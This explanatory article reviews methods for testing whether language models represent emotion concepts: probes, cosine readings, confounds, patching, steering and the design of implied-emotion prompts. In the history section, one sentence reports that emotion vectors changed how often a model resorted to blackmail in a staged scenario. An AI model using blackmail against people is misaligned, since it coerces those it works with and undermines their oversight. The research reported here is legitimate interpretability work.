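# Testing whether language models internally represent emotion concepts

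## What the test has to show

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. When a user reports a death in the family, such a model will usually write that it is sorry. The model may compute a representation of sadness in general and use it to produce the reply, or it may only have learned which words tend to follow which, without forming a concept of sadness. Researchers use the term "emotion concept" for the general idea of an emotion, as distinct from the word for it or the experience of feeling it. Since 2023, several groups have tried to tell these two cases apart by examining the numbers a model computes while producing its output.

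If a detector computes an anger score from a model's internal activations and gives the sentence "I am furious about this" a high score, it may be responding to anger, to the word "furious", which a text search would also find, or to the general tone of a complaint. All three occur together in the sentence, so the score can't show which one the detector picked up. A better test is a scene in which a woman opens the company newsletter and finds her design, the product of eight months of evenings, printed under her manager's name. Most readers see anger in this scene too, even though it doesn't contain the word "furious". But the scene is also about work, so a detector for office disputes would give it a high score as well.

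### What the detector works with

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers and lists of 2,048 numbers. An activation is the list that the model computes for one token at one layer.

Each layer has two working parts. An attention unit gathers information from the current token and the ones before it, and a feed-forward unit then processes the result for that token alone. Both add their output to the list that came in. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write the step like this, for token t at layer l:

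h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

Here h is the activation, a the attention output and m the feed-forward output. Researchers call the running total h the residual stream. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the activation for "furious" in the example sentence cannot reflect the words "about this". Only the last token's activation can draw on the whole text, so Tak and colleagues take most of their readings there. In one model they also checked the last five tokens and found that the emotion signal grew stronger towards the end.

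A list of 2,048 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Most work in this area rests on the hypothesis that models encode many properties as directions in that space, so that "more anger" means "further along this arrow". An emotion vector is such a direction for one emotion concept, and researchers usually find it by subtracting averages. To read how far an activation x extends along a direction v, they take the dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The dot product grows with the length of the activation, so many studies divide it by both lengths, which gives the cosine:

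cos(x, v) = (x · v) / (|x| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, with x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the dot product is 3, the lengths are 5 and 1, and the cosine is 0.6. In thousands of dimensions, two random arrows are almost always close to a right angle, so even a modest cosine can be a sign that two directions are related. For example, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to look for a direction from negative to positive sentiment in the first layer of a small model, GPT-2. The five directions had cosines between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.024 with a random direction.

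A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that predicts a label from an activation. For several emotions, it has the form ŷ = Wᵀx + b, where x is the activation, W contains one direction per emotion, and b contains one constant per emotion. The probe predicts the emotion with the largest entry in ŷ. Researchers train the probe on labelled texts without changing the language model.

With so many dimensions, a probe can succeed too easily. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) trains probes on 192 short texts, half emotional and half neutral. A linear probe on 2,048 numbers can almost always split 192 texts into two groups, even random ones. Success on the training texts is therefore not evidence that the probe has found emotion, and the researcher has to test it on texts held out from training. The choice of held-out texts also matters. If every angry text in the collection happens to be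 about an office, and the researcher holds out single texts at random, a probe that detects offices will pass the test. Tigges and colleagues instead fitted their directions on adjectives and tested them on verbs.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, also written AUROC, which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Say three angry texts score 5, 3 and 2, and three neutral texts score 4, 1 and 0. The angry text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector reaches 1.0. Accuracy has a different chance level, since a random guess among eight emotions is right 12.5 percent of the time. In one place, Keeman mistakenly gives that figure as the chance level for an eight-emotion AUROC. The reported AUROCs, 0.93 to 0.99 on texts without emotion words, are still high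 compared with the correct chance level of 0.5.

### Four claims

People who say that a model "represents" anger may mean any of four things:

1. A probe can decode the emotion label from the model's activations.
2. What the probe decodes is the emotion concept, and not the emotion word or the topic of the text.
3. The model uses this information when it produces its output.
4. The model has the emotion.

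Decoding is a weak test of representation. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on what different disciplines mean by representation, counts any internal state that carries information about something as the lowest level of representation, whether or not the information affects behaviour. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents excitement, and any hidden layer of a network represents the network's input. If the input contains "furious", we should expect some trace of the word to survive. When the texts contain emotion words, Keeman's probes score an AUC of at least 0.998 in all six models tested. A high AUC on held-out texts is good evidence that the label can be decoded, but weak evidence of anything more. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, gets much of the same decoding from fixed word vectors, without a language model.

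Before concluding from a predicted label that a model represents an emotion concept, a researcher has to rule out two simpler explanations. One is the keyword confound, in which a test detects emotion words and not the concept. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, gives the example "I was devastated by the loss". A probe that returns "sadness" for this sentence may be responding to the loss or to the word "devastated". To avoid the confound, Keeman describes a kitchen table laid for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold, and a photograph and a small urn across from a woman's seat. A program that counts emotion words would find only "cold", which here describes the coffee.

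A test may detect the subject of a text instead of the emotion it implies, a problem called the topic confound. If all the sad texts in a collection are about illness and all the neutral ones are about gardening, a probe that detects only references to hospitals will get a perfect score. Removing the emotion words does not help, because words like "ward" and "scan" remain. The remedy is to separate emotion from topic when writing the texts. Keeman uses grief texts about bereavement, the end of a career and the end of a relationship, and pairs each emotional text with a neutral one from the same domain.

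Whether a test gives evidence about the concept thus depends more on how its texts are designed than on how high the score is. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports an especially tightly controlled experiment. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer Anthropic, messages in which a user reports taking Tylenol, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading for "afraid" went up and the reading for "calm" went down. When the team compared 1,000 mg with 8,000 mg layer by layer, using the direction for "terrified", the early layers showed no clear difference and the late ones a large one. This is consistent with the model combining the number with the drug and the rest of the message, rather than just detecting large numbers.

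None of this shows that the model uses what a probe finds, which may play no part in what the model writes next. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), standard probing addresses only the first of three criteria that mainstream philosophical theories set for representation, and showing use requires intervening on the activations themselves. In one such intervention, called patching, Tak and colleagues copied activations from a text with one emotion into the model's run on a text with another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying at early layers had no effect, but from about layer 10 of 16 the answer usually changed to the copied emotion. Tigges and colleagues instead removed the sentiment direction from the activations, which reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on one-sentence film reviews by 76 percent. Other studies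 add a vector to the activations, which is called steering.

A causal result can show that a model uses a representation, but not that it represents an emotion concept, because the model could be using a detector for emotion words. Keeman objects that the texts in Tak's study contain explicit emotion vocabulary. If so, the patching in that study leaves open whether the model uses a representation of anger or a detector for words like "furious". A convincing case needs both the controlled texts and the intervention, ideally on the same representation.

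Even if the other three claims hold, it does not follow that the model has the emotion. People can also use the concept of rage without being enraged, as when a reader recognises the anger in the newsletter scene while feeling calm. Sofroniew and colleagues list several facets of human emotion, including the concept, the behaviour that expresses it, the bodily correlates and the subjective experience. Their vectors concern the concept and its influence on behaviour. The same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, of fictional characters and of the assistant that the model plays, and sometimes they respond when nobody in the text has the emotion. In the comparison of 1,000 and 8,000 mg, the user writes that he feels great, but the "terrified" reading taken on his own words still rises with the dose, which the team interprets as an assessment of the situation.

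Sofroniew and colleagues use the phrase "functional emotions", which can mislead, for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble human ones and are driven by representations of emotion concepts. The phrase therefore belongs with the claim about use. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the plain-language summary of the study, says that "none of this tells us" whether models feel anything. Keeman also separates use from feeling. No result from any step of the test described here could establish whether a model feels anything.

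### How the question arose

Researchers were using these methods before the question was widely debated. In 2023 Tigges and colleagues found that a single direction captured most of the difference between positive and negative text in several small models. How a text uses its sentiment words may complicate this finding, and *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction may not be enough. Also in 2023, *Representation Engineering* tested six emotions using more than 1,200 short scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote without keywords that would reveal the emotion, and found that the activations of a Llama 2 chat model formed clusters by emotion. Keeman's claim that every earlier study relied on explicit emotion words is therefore too strong. *Representation Engineering* disclaims any proof that the model has emotions, but it also says that the model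 can track "its *own* emotional responses", which its evidence does not show. In 2025 Tak and colleagues traced how ten open models infer emotions, and Reichman, Avsian and Heck, in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, compared emotion directions across eight human-written datasets in several languages. The question became prominent in April 2026, when Sofroniew and colleagues published vectors for 171 emotion concepts in a former frontier model and reported that some of them changed how often the model resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. By September, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) had followed up on this work using an open model from Google's Gemma family.

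### The steps in order

No single study carries out the whole test in its best form. Put together from the existing work, it runs as follows:

1. Choose the emotions, and decide whose they are: the user's, a character's or the assistant's.
2. Write implied-emotion prompts, texts whose situation would evoke the emotion in a person but which name no emotion.
3. Write neutral prompts on the same topics, with nothing at stake for anyone in them.
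4. Run the model on all the texts, record its activations, and derive an emotion vector or a probe for each emotion.
5. Score held-out texts, first emotional against neutral and then one emotion against another, such as fear against exasperation.
6. Repeat the scoring with a method that has only word associations to go on, and see how much of the result remains.
7. Change the activations along the emotion vector and check whether the model's output changes accordingly.

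## Choosing which emotions, and whose, to test

Before writing any prompts, a tester has to decide which emotions to look for and whose. Both decisions limit what a good score can show. A probe that separates happy texts from sad ones may detect only pleasantness. A high "afraid" reading on a user's message could reflect fear in the user, in someone the user is writing about, or in the reply the model is about to produce.

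### The available lists

Sofroniew and colleagues used the longest list in these studies, 171 English words from "afraid" to "worthless". With a list this long, a tester can check whether a model has different directions for similar emotions, such as "exasperated" and "annoyed". But the list also contains near-synonyms like "irate", "furious" and "enraged". People would struggle to sort texts into those three, so a model's failure to do so is only weak evidence that it doesn't represent emotion concepts. Some entries, such as "sleepy", "stubborn" and "alert", may not be emotions.

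The researchers grouped the 171 vectors into ten clusters by similarity and had Claude name them. The largest, "Fear and Overwhelm", has 41 words and includes "amazed" and "puzzled" as well as "terrified". The smallest, "Playful Amusement", has two. "Frustrated", "exasperated" and "impatient" are in "Hostile Anger" with "hateful", while "stuck" and "trapped" are in "Despair and Shame". The clusters come from Claude's own activations, so a test of whether Claude can tell them apart would be partly circular.

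Psychology offers much shorter lists. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people across cultures recognise six emotions from the face: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *Representation Engineering* tested the same six. Only happiness is clearly pleasant, and surprise can go either way, so a probe that picks out happiness may be detecting only pleasantness. A probe that distinguishes fear from anger or sadness is better evidence that the model represents specific emotions, because all three are unpleasant. The psychologist Robert Plutchik added trust and anticipation and arranged his eight emotions in opposite pairs, with fear opposite anger. This gives testers a prediction that could fail, because a model might instead place fear and anger close together as unpleasant emotions. Short lists may also be easier to work with. Reichman and colleagues could change which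 emotion a model perceived in a text, and their control was strongest for basic emotions.

Neither Ekman's nor Plutchik's list of emotions has a separate entry for frustration, and mid-length lists barely cover it. For example, Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared 21 emotion labels in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the labels ("afraid", "anxious" and "nervous") clearly concern possible harm, but only one ("exasperated") clearly concerns a blocked goal.

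Instead of a list of emotions, researchers can test a pair of axes, valence and arousal. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, follow a psychological tradition in which the two axes describe "core affect", a continuous background state, rather than emotions themselves. On this view, a person has an emotion when they attribute that state to a cause and name it. For example, a pleasant, highly activated state becomes surprise or excitement when someone attributes it to an unexpected gift.

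The valence and arousal axes can accommodate any emotion, including those on no list. But fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a model that represented only these two dimensions would have trouble distinguishing fear of a burglar from anger at a queue-jumper. Arousal is also hard to read from single words. When Sun and colleagues compared readings from Llama 3.1 8B with human ratings of 44,728 words, the correlation reached 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Because arousal depends heavily on the situation, as they point out, a tester interested in it needs to use scenes rather than single words.

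### Four groups defined by situation

A coarser division sorts emotions into positive, threat, frustration and general negative groups. It is a practical scheme, not a theory of emotion. Its main advantage is that three of the four groups are unpleasant, so a method that detects only pleasantness can't tell those three apart. It also compares threat with frustration directly, whereas the short lists do so only through fear and anger.

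Since the test texts name no emotion, the definitions must specify what kind of situation each group requires. Suppose Ana is going to the airport to see her brother before he moves abroad. Her train is forty minutes late and has stopped within sight of the terminal. The group this scene belongs to depends on one further fact about her brother's flight.

| Group | What the situation requires | The fact about the flight | Matching words from the 171 |
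|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | A goal met or a good received | The airline has moved it to tomorrow, so they have the whole evening | happy, pleased, grateful |
| Threat | Possible harm still ahead | The gate closes in twenty minutes | afraid, nervous, worried |
| Frustration | A goal that something is blocking | It leaves in four hours | frustrated, exasperated, impatient |
| General negative | A loss or bad outcome already settled | It left ten minutes ago | sad, heartbroken, regretful |

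The train, the delay and the brother stay the same in all four versions, so a detector for travel trouble would score them alike. To tell the versions apart, a model has to combine the flight with what Ana wants. Time alone can also change which group the scene belongs to. If the train doesn't start again, the threat version becomes the general negative version within half an hour. Plutchik's theory similarly links fear to a threat, anger to an obstacle, joy to gaining something valued and sadness to losing it.

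Anger can fall into more than one group. By the definitions above, the newsletter scene is general negative if the matter is closed, and frustration if the woman is still trying to get the credit for her design. It is anger because somebody is to blame, but the definitions of the four groups don't include blame. If every frustration text has a culprit and no threat text does, a probe can separate the two by detecting blame instead of the emotions. To avoid this, a tester can make anger a fifth category, or include many obstacles that are nobody's fault, such as a red signal.

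Anxiety about a deadline usually combines two groups, threat and obstacle. In the threat version of Ana's scene, the closing gate is a possible harm, but the stopped train is also an obstacle. Writers can separate the two by removing each in turn. With four hours to spare, the stopped train is still annoying, and with the train moving again, the closing gate is still worrying. A text meant to convey only threat should therefore have the train moving. The mixture is also common outside experiments. In transcripts from Claude's training, Sofroniew and colleagues found the "frustrated" vector active when a program's interface didn't respond as Claude expected, and the "panicked" vector active when an interface was stuck or broken.

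Relief is positive by the definitions because the person gains something good, their safety. But it requires a danger that has passed, and most of a relief text may describe that danger. An average over the whole text would then mix the danger with the happy ending, while a reading at the last token is more likely to reflect the ending. Relief is a poor choice for a first test because a failure on it is hard to interpret. Surprise and disgust don't fit naturally into any of the four groups, so it's better to leave them out.

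### Appraisals and emotions

Defining emotions by situation has a basis in appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which emotions result from how people evaluate events. These evaluations, or appraisals, include how pleasant and how sudden an event is, who caused it and how much control the person has. Two passengers on the same late train can have different emotions because they appraise the delay differently. Tak and colleagues give the example of guilt and sadness. Both follow bad events, but guilt also involves "self-agency", the person's sense of having caused the event.

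Their study tested whether language models contain anything that corresponds to appraisals. The texts came from crowd-enVENT, a collection in which people describe an event from their own lives, label it with one of 13 emotions or neutral states, and rate it on appraisal scales from 1 to 5. One writer baked a strawberry cobbler and reported pride, with pleasantness at 5 and "other-agency" (someone else caused it) at 1. Another, whose housemate attacked them with a knife, reported fear, with pleasantness at 1 and other-agency at 5. The labels include anger, boredom and relief, but not frustration.

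The team gave these texts to ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. Each model had to name the writer's emotion as its next word, and the team considered only the words on the list. The models' accuracy was roughly 40 percent or higher, compared with about 50 percent for human readers of the same collection and around 7 percent for chance. For the rest of the study, the team kept only the texts where the model's answer matched the writer's, at least 2,700 per model. The results therefore describe only how a model processes emotion when it identifies the emotion correctly.

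In all ten models, the emotion became readable around the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probe accuracy levelled off at layer 10, the same layer where patching whole activations began to work. Patching only the attention output changed the answer in a narrow band of layers, 9 to 11 in this model, and patching only the feed-forward output worked in slightly later layers. From layer 9 on, the last token attended to the emotionally important words of the text. Tak and colleagues conclude that attention units in the middle layers gather emotional information from the text and add it to the last token's activation.

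A small neural network probe did considerably better than a linear one on earlier layers, so they contain some of this information, but not as a simple direction. Because the prompt asks for an emotion, the middle layers might only be where answers of any kind form. The team's control task is evidence against this, since it had similar syntax but no emotion, and the final layers mattered most.

The researchers then changed the appraisals inside Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a linear probe to predict each appraisal rating, which gave them one direction per appraisal. These directions overlap, since unpleasant events, for example, are often sudden. To isolate one appraisal, they removed the part of its direction that the other appraisals could account for, and called the remainder z. They added z to the activation x at layer 9:

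x′ = x + β · z / |z|

The number β sets the strength of the change, and a negative β lowers the appraisal. Raising other-agency made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it increased "guilt". Raising pleasantness increased "joy" and "pride", while lowering it increased "sadness", "guilt" and "anger". Appraisal theory predicts all of these effects. Making the same change at earlier layers gave psychologically implausible results, and making it at later layers had no effect.

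The result of raising pleasantness and other-agency together is unclear because the paper's main text reports more "pride" and no further "joy", while a figure caption reports more "joy". The paper associates pride with having caused something oneself, so only the caption's version would fit the theory. Tak and colleagues also tested the intervention on only one small model. They warn that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions in the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals instead.

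The study also shows a problem with defining any emotion by situation. A model could represent that a goal is blocked without representing frustration, so a probe trained on the four groups might detect only the blocked goal. In Llama 3.2 1B, the directions for appraisals and emotions lined up in the early layers but were almost at right angles by the last one, so the two are at least partly separate. A tester who wants to claim more than "the model detects blocked goals" should check that the same direction also responds when people show frustration in other ways, such as gesture or tone of voice.

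### Whose emotion is it?

The emotion in a text may belong to a character, the user or the assistant. These emotions often coincide, as when the assistant shares a user's delight. To separate them, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages where the reply should have a different tone from the message. In one, a user has had chest pains for weeks and is sure that it's nothing. The team took one reading at the end of the user's message and another at the colon after the label "Assistant", the last token before the reply. For all eight messages, the "loving" reading was considerably higher at the colon. Readings there also predicted the emotional content of the reply much better (a correlation of 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (0.59). This suggests that readings at the colon mostly reflect the coming reply.

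One explanation would be that the model has one set of directions for the user's emotions and another for the assistant's. The team tested this with dialogues between a person and an AI, in which they had assigned each speaker an emotion at random. They computed four sets of vectors:

- the person's emotion, from the person's turns
- the person's emotion, from the AI's turns
- the AI's emotion, from the AI's turns
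- the AI's emotion, from the person's turns

The vectors for the person's emotion on the person's own turns closely matched those for the AI's emotion on the AI's own turns. The two sets for the party who was not speaking also matched each other. But the vectors for the present speaker were almost at right angles to those for the other speaker, so the person's emotion had different vectors depending on whose turn it was. If the model kept a separate set of directions for the user, those vectors should have been alike. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the two roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The vectors in these dialogues therefore depend on who is speaking. The researchers found no directions reserved for the assistant, though they can't rule out that some exist.

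The other-speaker vectors also seem to include the present speaker's reaction. The vector for the other speaker's anger was closest to the present speaker's "sorry" and "guilty" vectors, with cosines of about 0.35. When the team added the vector for the other speaker's fear while Claude answered a plain greeting, Claude reassured the user that they were safe. These overlaps may come partly from the dialogues, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them itself and may have written more convincing ones when the two assigned emotions went together naturally.

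### An emotion at a token, not a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors as "local", meaning that they reflect whichever emotion concept matters for the current phrase or the next one. By contrast, people who receive terrible news stay sad while they read a cheerful sentence a minute later.

Part of the evidence comes from sentences about two people with different emotions, such as one tense and one calm. When a later sentence mentioned the calm person again, even just as "her", the reading for calm was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when that person is mentioned, rather than keep it active throughout.

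Local representations can still reflect earlier context. In another experiment, a user planning an anniversary party wrote that the marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described the party in identical words. On those shared words, the "happy" reading differed little between the two versions in the early layers. In the late layers it was higher in the "really good" version, and the gap was large at the colon before the reply.

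The team also searched directly for a lasting state. They trained a probe on dialogues and stories where the speaker's emotion was openly expressed, hidden, or irrelevant to what the speaker was saying. On held-out examples, the probe chose the correct emotion from 15 options 76 percent of the time when the speaker hid it and 39 percent of the time when the conversation was about something neutral, compared with 6.7 percent by chance. But the probe may have detected traces of the texts' introductions rather than a lasting state, because the instructions for generating the texts required an introduction that stated the speaker's emotion outright. The probe also did badly on ordinary documents, where the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training texts.

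The researchers don't conclude that the model has no lasting emotional state. Such a state could take a form that linear probes miss. The model may also work without one, because attention can retrieve information from earlier tokens whenever an emotion becomes relevant. Consistently sad replies could come from retrieving the same information each time.

### Third-person, first-person and chat prompts

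In a third-person scene, the emotion should belong to one character, and the reading should come from a point where that character's situation is relevant to the text. If a scene in which Ana is threatened ends with two sentences about the station café, a low "afraid" reading on the last token doesn't show that the model failed to represent the threat. Characters who hide their emotions cause a similar problem. Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "emotion deflection" vectors, which respond when a situation implies anger but the speaker stays polite. These had little in common with the ordinary "angry" vector. A scene with a composed character may therefore give a low "angry" reading even if the model represents the reason for anger.

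Jeong used third-person scenes because they avoid role-play. Asking a model to speak as someone with an emotion can shift the direction that a researcher extracts, sometimes by a lot. When Jeong compared vectors from texts that a model read with vectors from texts that it wrote, the two sets arranged the emotions very differently. The correlation between the arrangements was 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B. Numerical precision and other settings also affect such comparisons, but researchers clearly can't safely substitute a vector from reading for one from writing.

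In a first-person text, the narrator is the present speaker. Such texts suit vectors made from stories, because those vectors resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the other-speaker ones, though the match is weaker for "calm" and "loving" than for most emotions. Instructions around the text can change whose emotion is being tested. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about appraisals, tells the model to imagine being the person who wrote the story and to answer in the first person. This is reasonable for grading answers, but it merges the writer with the speaker of the answer, so a tester reading activations could not tell the two apart.

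In chat prompts, whose emotion a reading reflects depends largely on where the tester takes it. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude twelve messages that each implied a different emotion and took readings at the colon just before Claude's reply. The "loving" vector was active for all of them, including one from a user whose home someone was breaking into. That makes sense if the model was preparing a kind reply, but it would be wrong as a measure of the user's emotion. To measure the user's emotion, a tester should take the reading on the user's own words or use other-speaker vectors on the assistant's turn. If Ana types her story into a chatbot and "afraid" is high on her last word but low at the colon, the model may have registered the threat and be about to answer calmly.

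## Writing prompts that imply an emotion without naming it

After deciding which emotions to test for and whose they are, the tester needs texts that imply each emotion without naming it. These texts should also avoid phrases like "fuming" and "lost his temper", which reveal anger as clearly as the word "angry" does. For the short scenes in *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman excluded emotion words, sentiment phrases and any description of a character's inner state.

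### From a situation to a finished text

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the situation in one line: what the person wants, and what has happened or may happen to it. Doing this first keeps the label from depending on how the text turns out.
2. List the banned words: the emotion word, its synonyms, their inflections and any set phrases. For rage, Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, bans "livid", "seething" and "furious", and also "fury", "furiously" and "lost his temper". It's safer to ban the words for every emotion in the test from every text, since "calm" in a threat scene is a clue too.
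3. Write the scene from events, objects and actions.
4. Search the text for the banned words, then run it through a larger emotion lexicon to find words that the list missed.
5. Rewrite whatever the search flags. Replacing "furious" with "red-faced" only swaps a keyword for a cliché, so the writer should usually change what happens in the sentence.

The four texts below are illustrations, one for each group of emotions. No study has used them. They share a character, an object and a setting, and none of them names an emotion.

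| Group | Illustrative text | Words that still hint |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The repairer laid the violin on the counter. Mara had learned to play on it. She had to tilt it towards the lamp to find where the crack had been. She tuned it and played until the two customers by the door stopped talking. | "where the crack had been", "stopped talking" |
| General negative | The repairer laid the violin on the counter in two pieces. Mara had learned to play on it. The wood, he said, was too thin to take the glue again. She closed the case over both halves and held it on her lap all the way home. | "in two pieces", "too thin", "held it" |
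| Threat | The repairer held the violin under the lamp. Mara had learned to play on it. The glue was an hour old, he said, and once he took off the clamp the back would either hold or split. He put two fingers on the screw. | "either", "split" |
| Frustration | The repairer finished the violin on Monday. Mara had learned to play on it. On Tuesday the shop closed early, on Wednesday the cabinet key snapped in the lock, and on Thursday the card machine went down. She could see the violin through the glass. She asked what time he opened on Friday. | "closed", "snapped", "went down", the run of weekdays |

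A writer can't remove every hint of the emotion, because a text without hints would describe no situation. But the writer can make single words unreliable as clues. All four violin texts contain a word for breakage, so a damage detector would have trouble telling them apart. The threat text depends on the clamp still being in place. If the repairer had already removed it, the same words about holding and splitting would describe a positive or a general negative scene. The frustration text is the weakest of the four, because three mishaps in a row are a recognisable pattern and "went down" is a stock phrase for a fault.

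### Anthropic's twelve messages

Sofroniew and colleagues recorded Claude's activation at the colon before its reply to each of their twelve implied-emotion messages, about two thirds of the way through the layers. They then computed the cosine between each activation and the vectors for all twelve target emotions. In the resulting 12-by-12 grid, messages and vectors are in the same order, so a vector that responds to its own message has a high cosine on the diagonal.

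| Target | Situation | Wording closest to a stated feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | A daughter takes her first steps | "precious moments" |
| Inspired | A documentary shows people rebuilding their lives | "this motivation" |
| Loving | The user has been married for 30 years | "still feel grateful" |
| Proud | A son with learning disabilities graduates top of his class | "celebrate" |
| Calm | The user drinks tea and watches the rain | "quiet afternoon" |
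| Desperate | An eviction notice follows 18 months without work | "I don't know what to do anymore" |
| Angry | A coworker wins promotion with the user's project | "I want to scream" |
| Guilty | The user went to a party and forgot a parent's birthday | "I feel terrible" |
| Sad | A dog dies after fourteen years | none |
| Afraid | Someone is breaking in and the user's phone is almost dead | none |
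| Nervous | The user has a job interview tomorrow | "can't stop running through" what could go wrong |
| Surprised | An old friend admits inventing her life story | "How do I even begin to process this?" |

The team reports a strong diagonal, meaning that prompts generally scored high on the emotions they implied. Good news raised the "happy" and "proud" readings, and loss and danger raised "sad" and "afraid", while messages about betrayal gave more mixed patterns. The values are small, and the colour scale of the published grid runs only from −0.10 to 0.10 (Hong, 2026, *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*).

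None of the messages contains its target word, but several contain other emotional language. "Grateful" is on the team's own list of 171 emotion words. "I feel terrible" is a sentiment phrase. "I want to scream", "this motivation" and the nervous user's racing thoughts describe an inner state. Under the rule in *Whether, Not Which*, at least five of the twelve messages would need rewriting.

These phrases probably don't account for the whole diagonal. "I feel terrible" fits guilt, grief or physical illness, so it explains a low "happy" reading on that message better than a high "guilty" one. "Scream" fits terror as well as anger. A tester can easily check by deleting the phrases and taking the readings again. The guilty message would still imply guilt through the party and the unmade phone call.

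The "loving" vector is active on all twelve messages, so a tester who picks the highest vector for each message may get "loving" on messages about other emotions. It would be fairer to check which message raises a given vector most, or to subtract each vector's average over the twelve messages before comparing. There is also only one message per emotion, so the result for sadness depends on a single message about a dog.

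Hong repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B in a self-published reproduction, using vectors made from that model's own stories. The intended emotion's vector ranked first on nine of the twelve messages, with an average rank of 1.33, so it must have ranked second, second and third on the other three. In an earlier run with 30 emotions instead of 171 and 50 stories per emotion instead of 1,200, it ranked first on six of the twelve, with an average rank of 3.17. More stories may have made the vectors more accurate, but the numbers of emotions and topics also increased.

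### Changing only a number

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote templates in which only a number changes. The Tylenol messages described earlier came from one of these. Another varies how many hours someone has gone without food.

Templates like these are hard to pass using vocabulary alone. A program that counts emotion words gives every version the same score, because the emotion words don't change. An average of fixed word vectors changes only by the vector for the number, and "8000" appears in texts about salaries, populations and mountains as well as overdoses. Barenholtz, who reproduces many other decoding results with such averages, accepts that they cannot test these templates. To raise "afraid" at 8,000 mg but not at 500 mg, the model has to combine the number with the unit and the drug.

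A positive result could still have two simpler explanations. If larger numbers are worse news in every template, a detector for large numbers will pass the test, so some templates should run the other way, such as "I have X days of insulin left", where low numbers are alarming. The model may also have read many texts in which "8000 mg" appears next to "overdose". Unlike a fixed vector per word, a language model can capture this kind of association between several words in context. Changing the unit would help test for it, because 8,000 micrograms of Tylenol is harmless.

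Hong tested six templates with four emotion vectors ("afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm") and checked whether each reading rose or fell as expected with the number in the prompt. Hong measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values. Of the 24 trends, 19 had the expected sign, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Twenty had an absolute correlation above 0.7, so at least one strong trend went in the wrong direction. Hong describes the readings as cosines but reports values up to 2.0. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, they are probably dot products.

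Number templates measure how strongly a situation implies an emotion. They are less useful for identifying which emotion it is, because a rising dose could raise the readings for "afraid", "worried" and "sad" together. To tell emotions apart, a tester needs many different scenes for each one.

### A set of scenes by one psychologist

The largest purpose-built collection is AIPsy-Affect, which Keeman released in April 2026. It contains 192 emotional scenes in the third person, four for each combination of eight emotions and six areas of life. The emotions are the intense forms of Plutchik's eight: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. The areas are financial betrayal, professional violation, medical or institutional failure, caregiving, inheritance and events witnessed in public. Keeman's earlier set had three areas. Using six makes it easier to tell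 a representation of rage from one of, say, stolen money, because rage appears in more settings and each setting appears with every emotion.

The published rage example contains no word for anger. A man looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund and sees a balance of zero and six withdrawals signed by his brother, each just small enough to avoid being reported. In the week of the last withdrawal, the brother had sat at the man's table and advised him to save more for her. The man picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. He has thrown the papers on the floor, which is the most direct sign of anger in the scene. Each scene also has a matched neutral version, and in this one's the fund has grown.

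Another 48 scenes have moderate intensity, two for each emotion in three of the six areas. These have lower stakes, more ambiguity or more distance in time. Keeman set the intensity levels by clinical judgement, not a score. The scenes let a tester check whether a reading grows with the strength of the implied emotion, as a detector of emotional content should, or depends only on which emotion is implied. They have no matched neutrals of their own.

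The collection covers the four groups unevenly. Terror belongs to the threat group and grief to the general negative group, but Plutchik's list has no frustration. The closest match is moderate rage, which Keeman describes as the irritation that builds up over a working day. The collection has only six of these scenes, and the definition doesn't require a blocked goal, so a tester interested in frustration will have to write most of the texts.

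### Checking the scenes for leaks

Keeman ran three programs over the texts. As a control, Keeman also scored 90 texts from crowd-enVENT that do contain emotion words.

VADER scores a text by combining fixed scores for how positive or negative each of its words is. It rated the emotional scenes as more negative than the neutral ones, by a margin far too large to be chance. Keeman looked for the cause and found that the texts contained 441 words with strong VADER scores, none of them the name of an emotion. The most frequent were "hand", "block", "clean" and "like", and "death" and "died" appeared eight times each.

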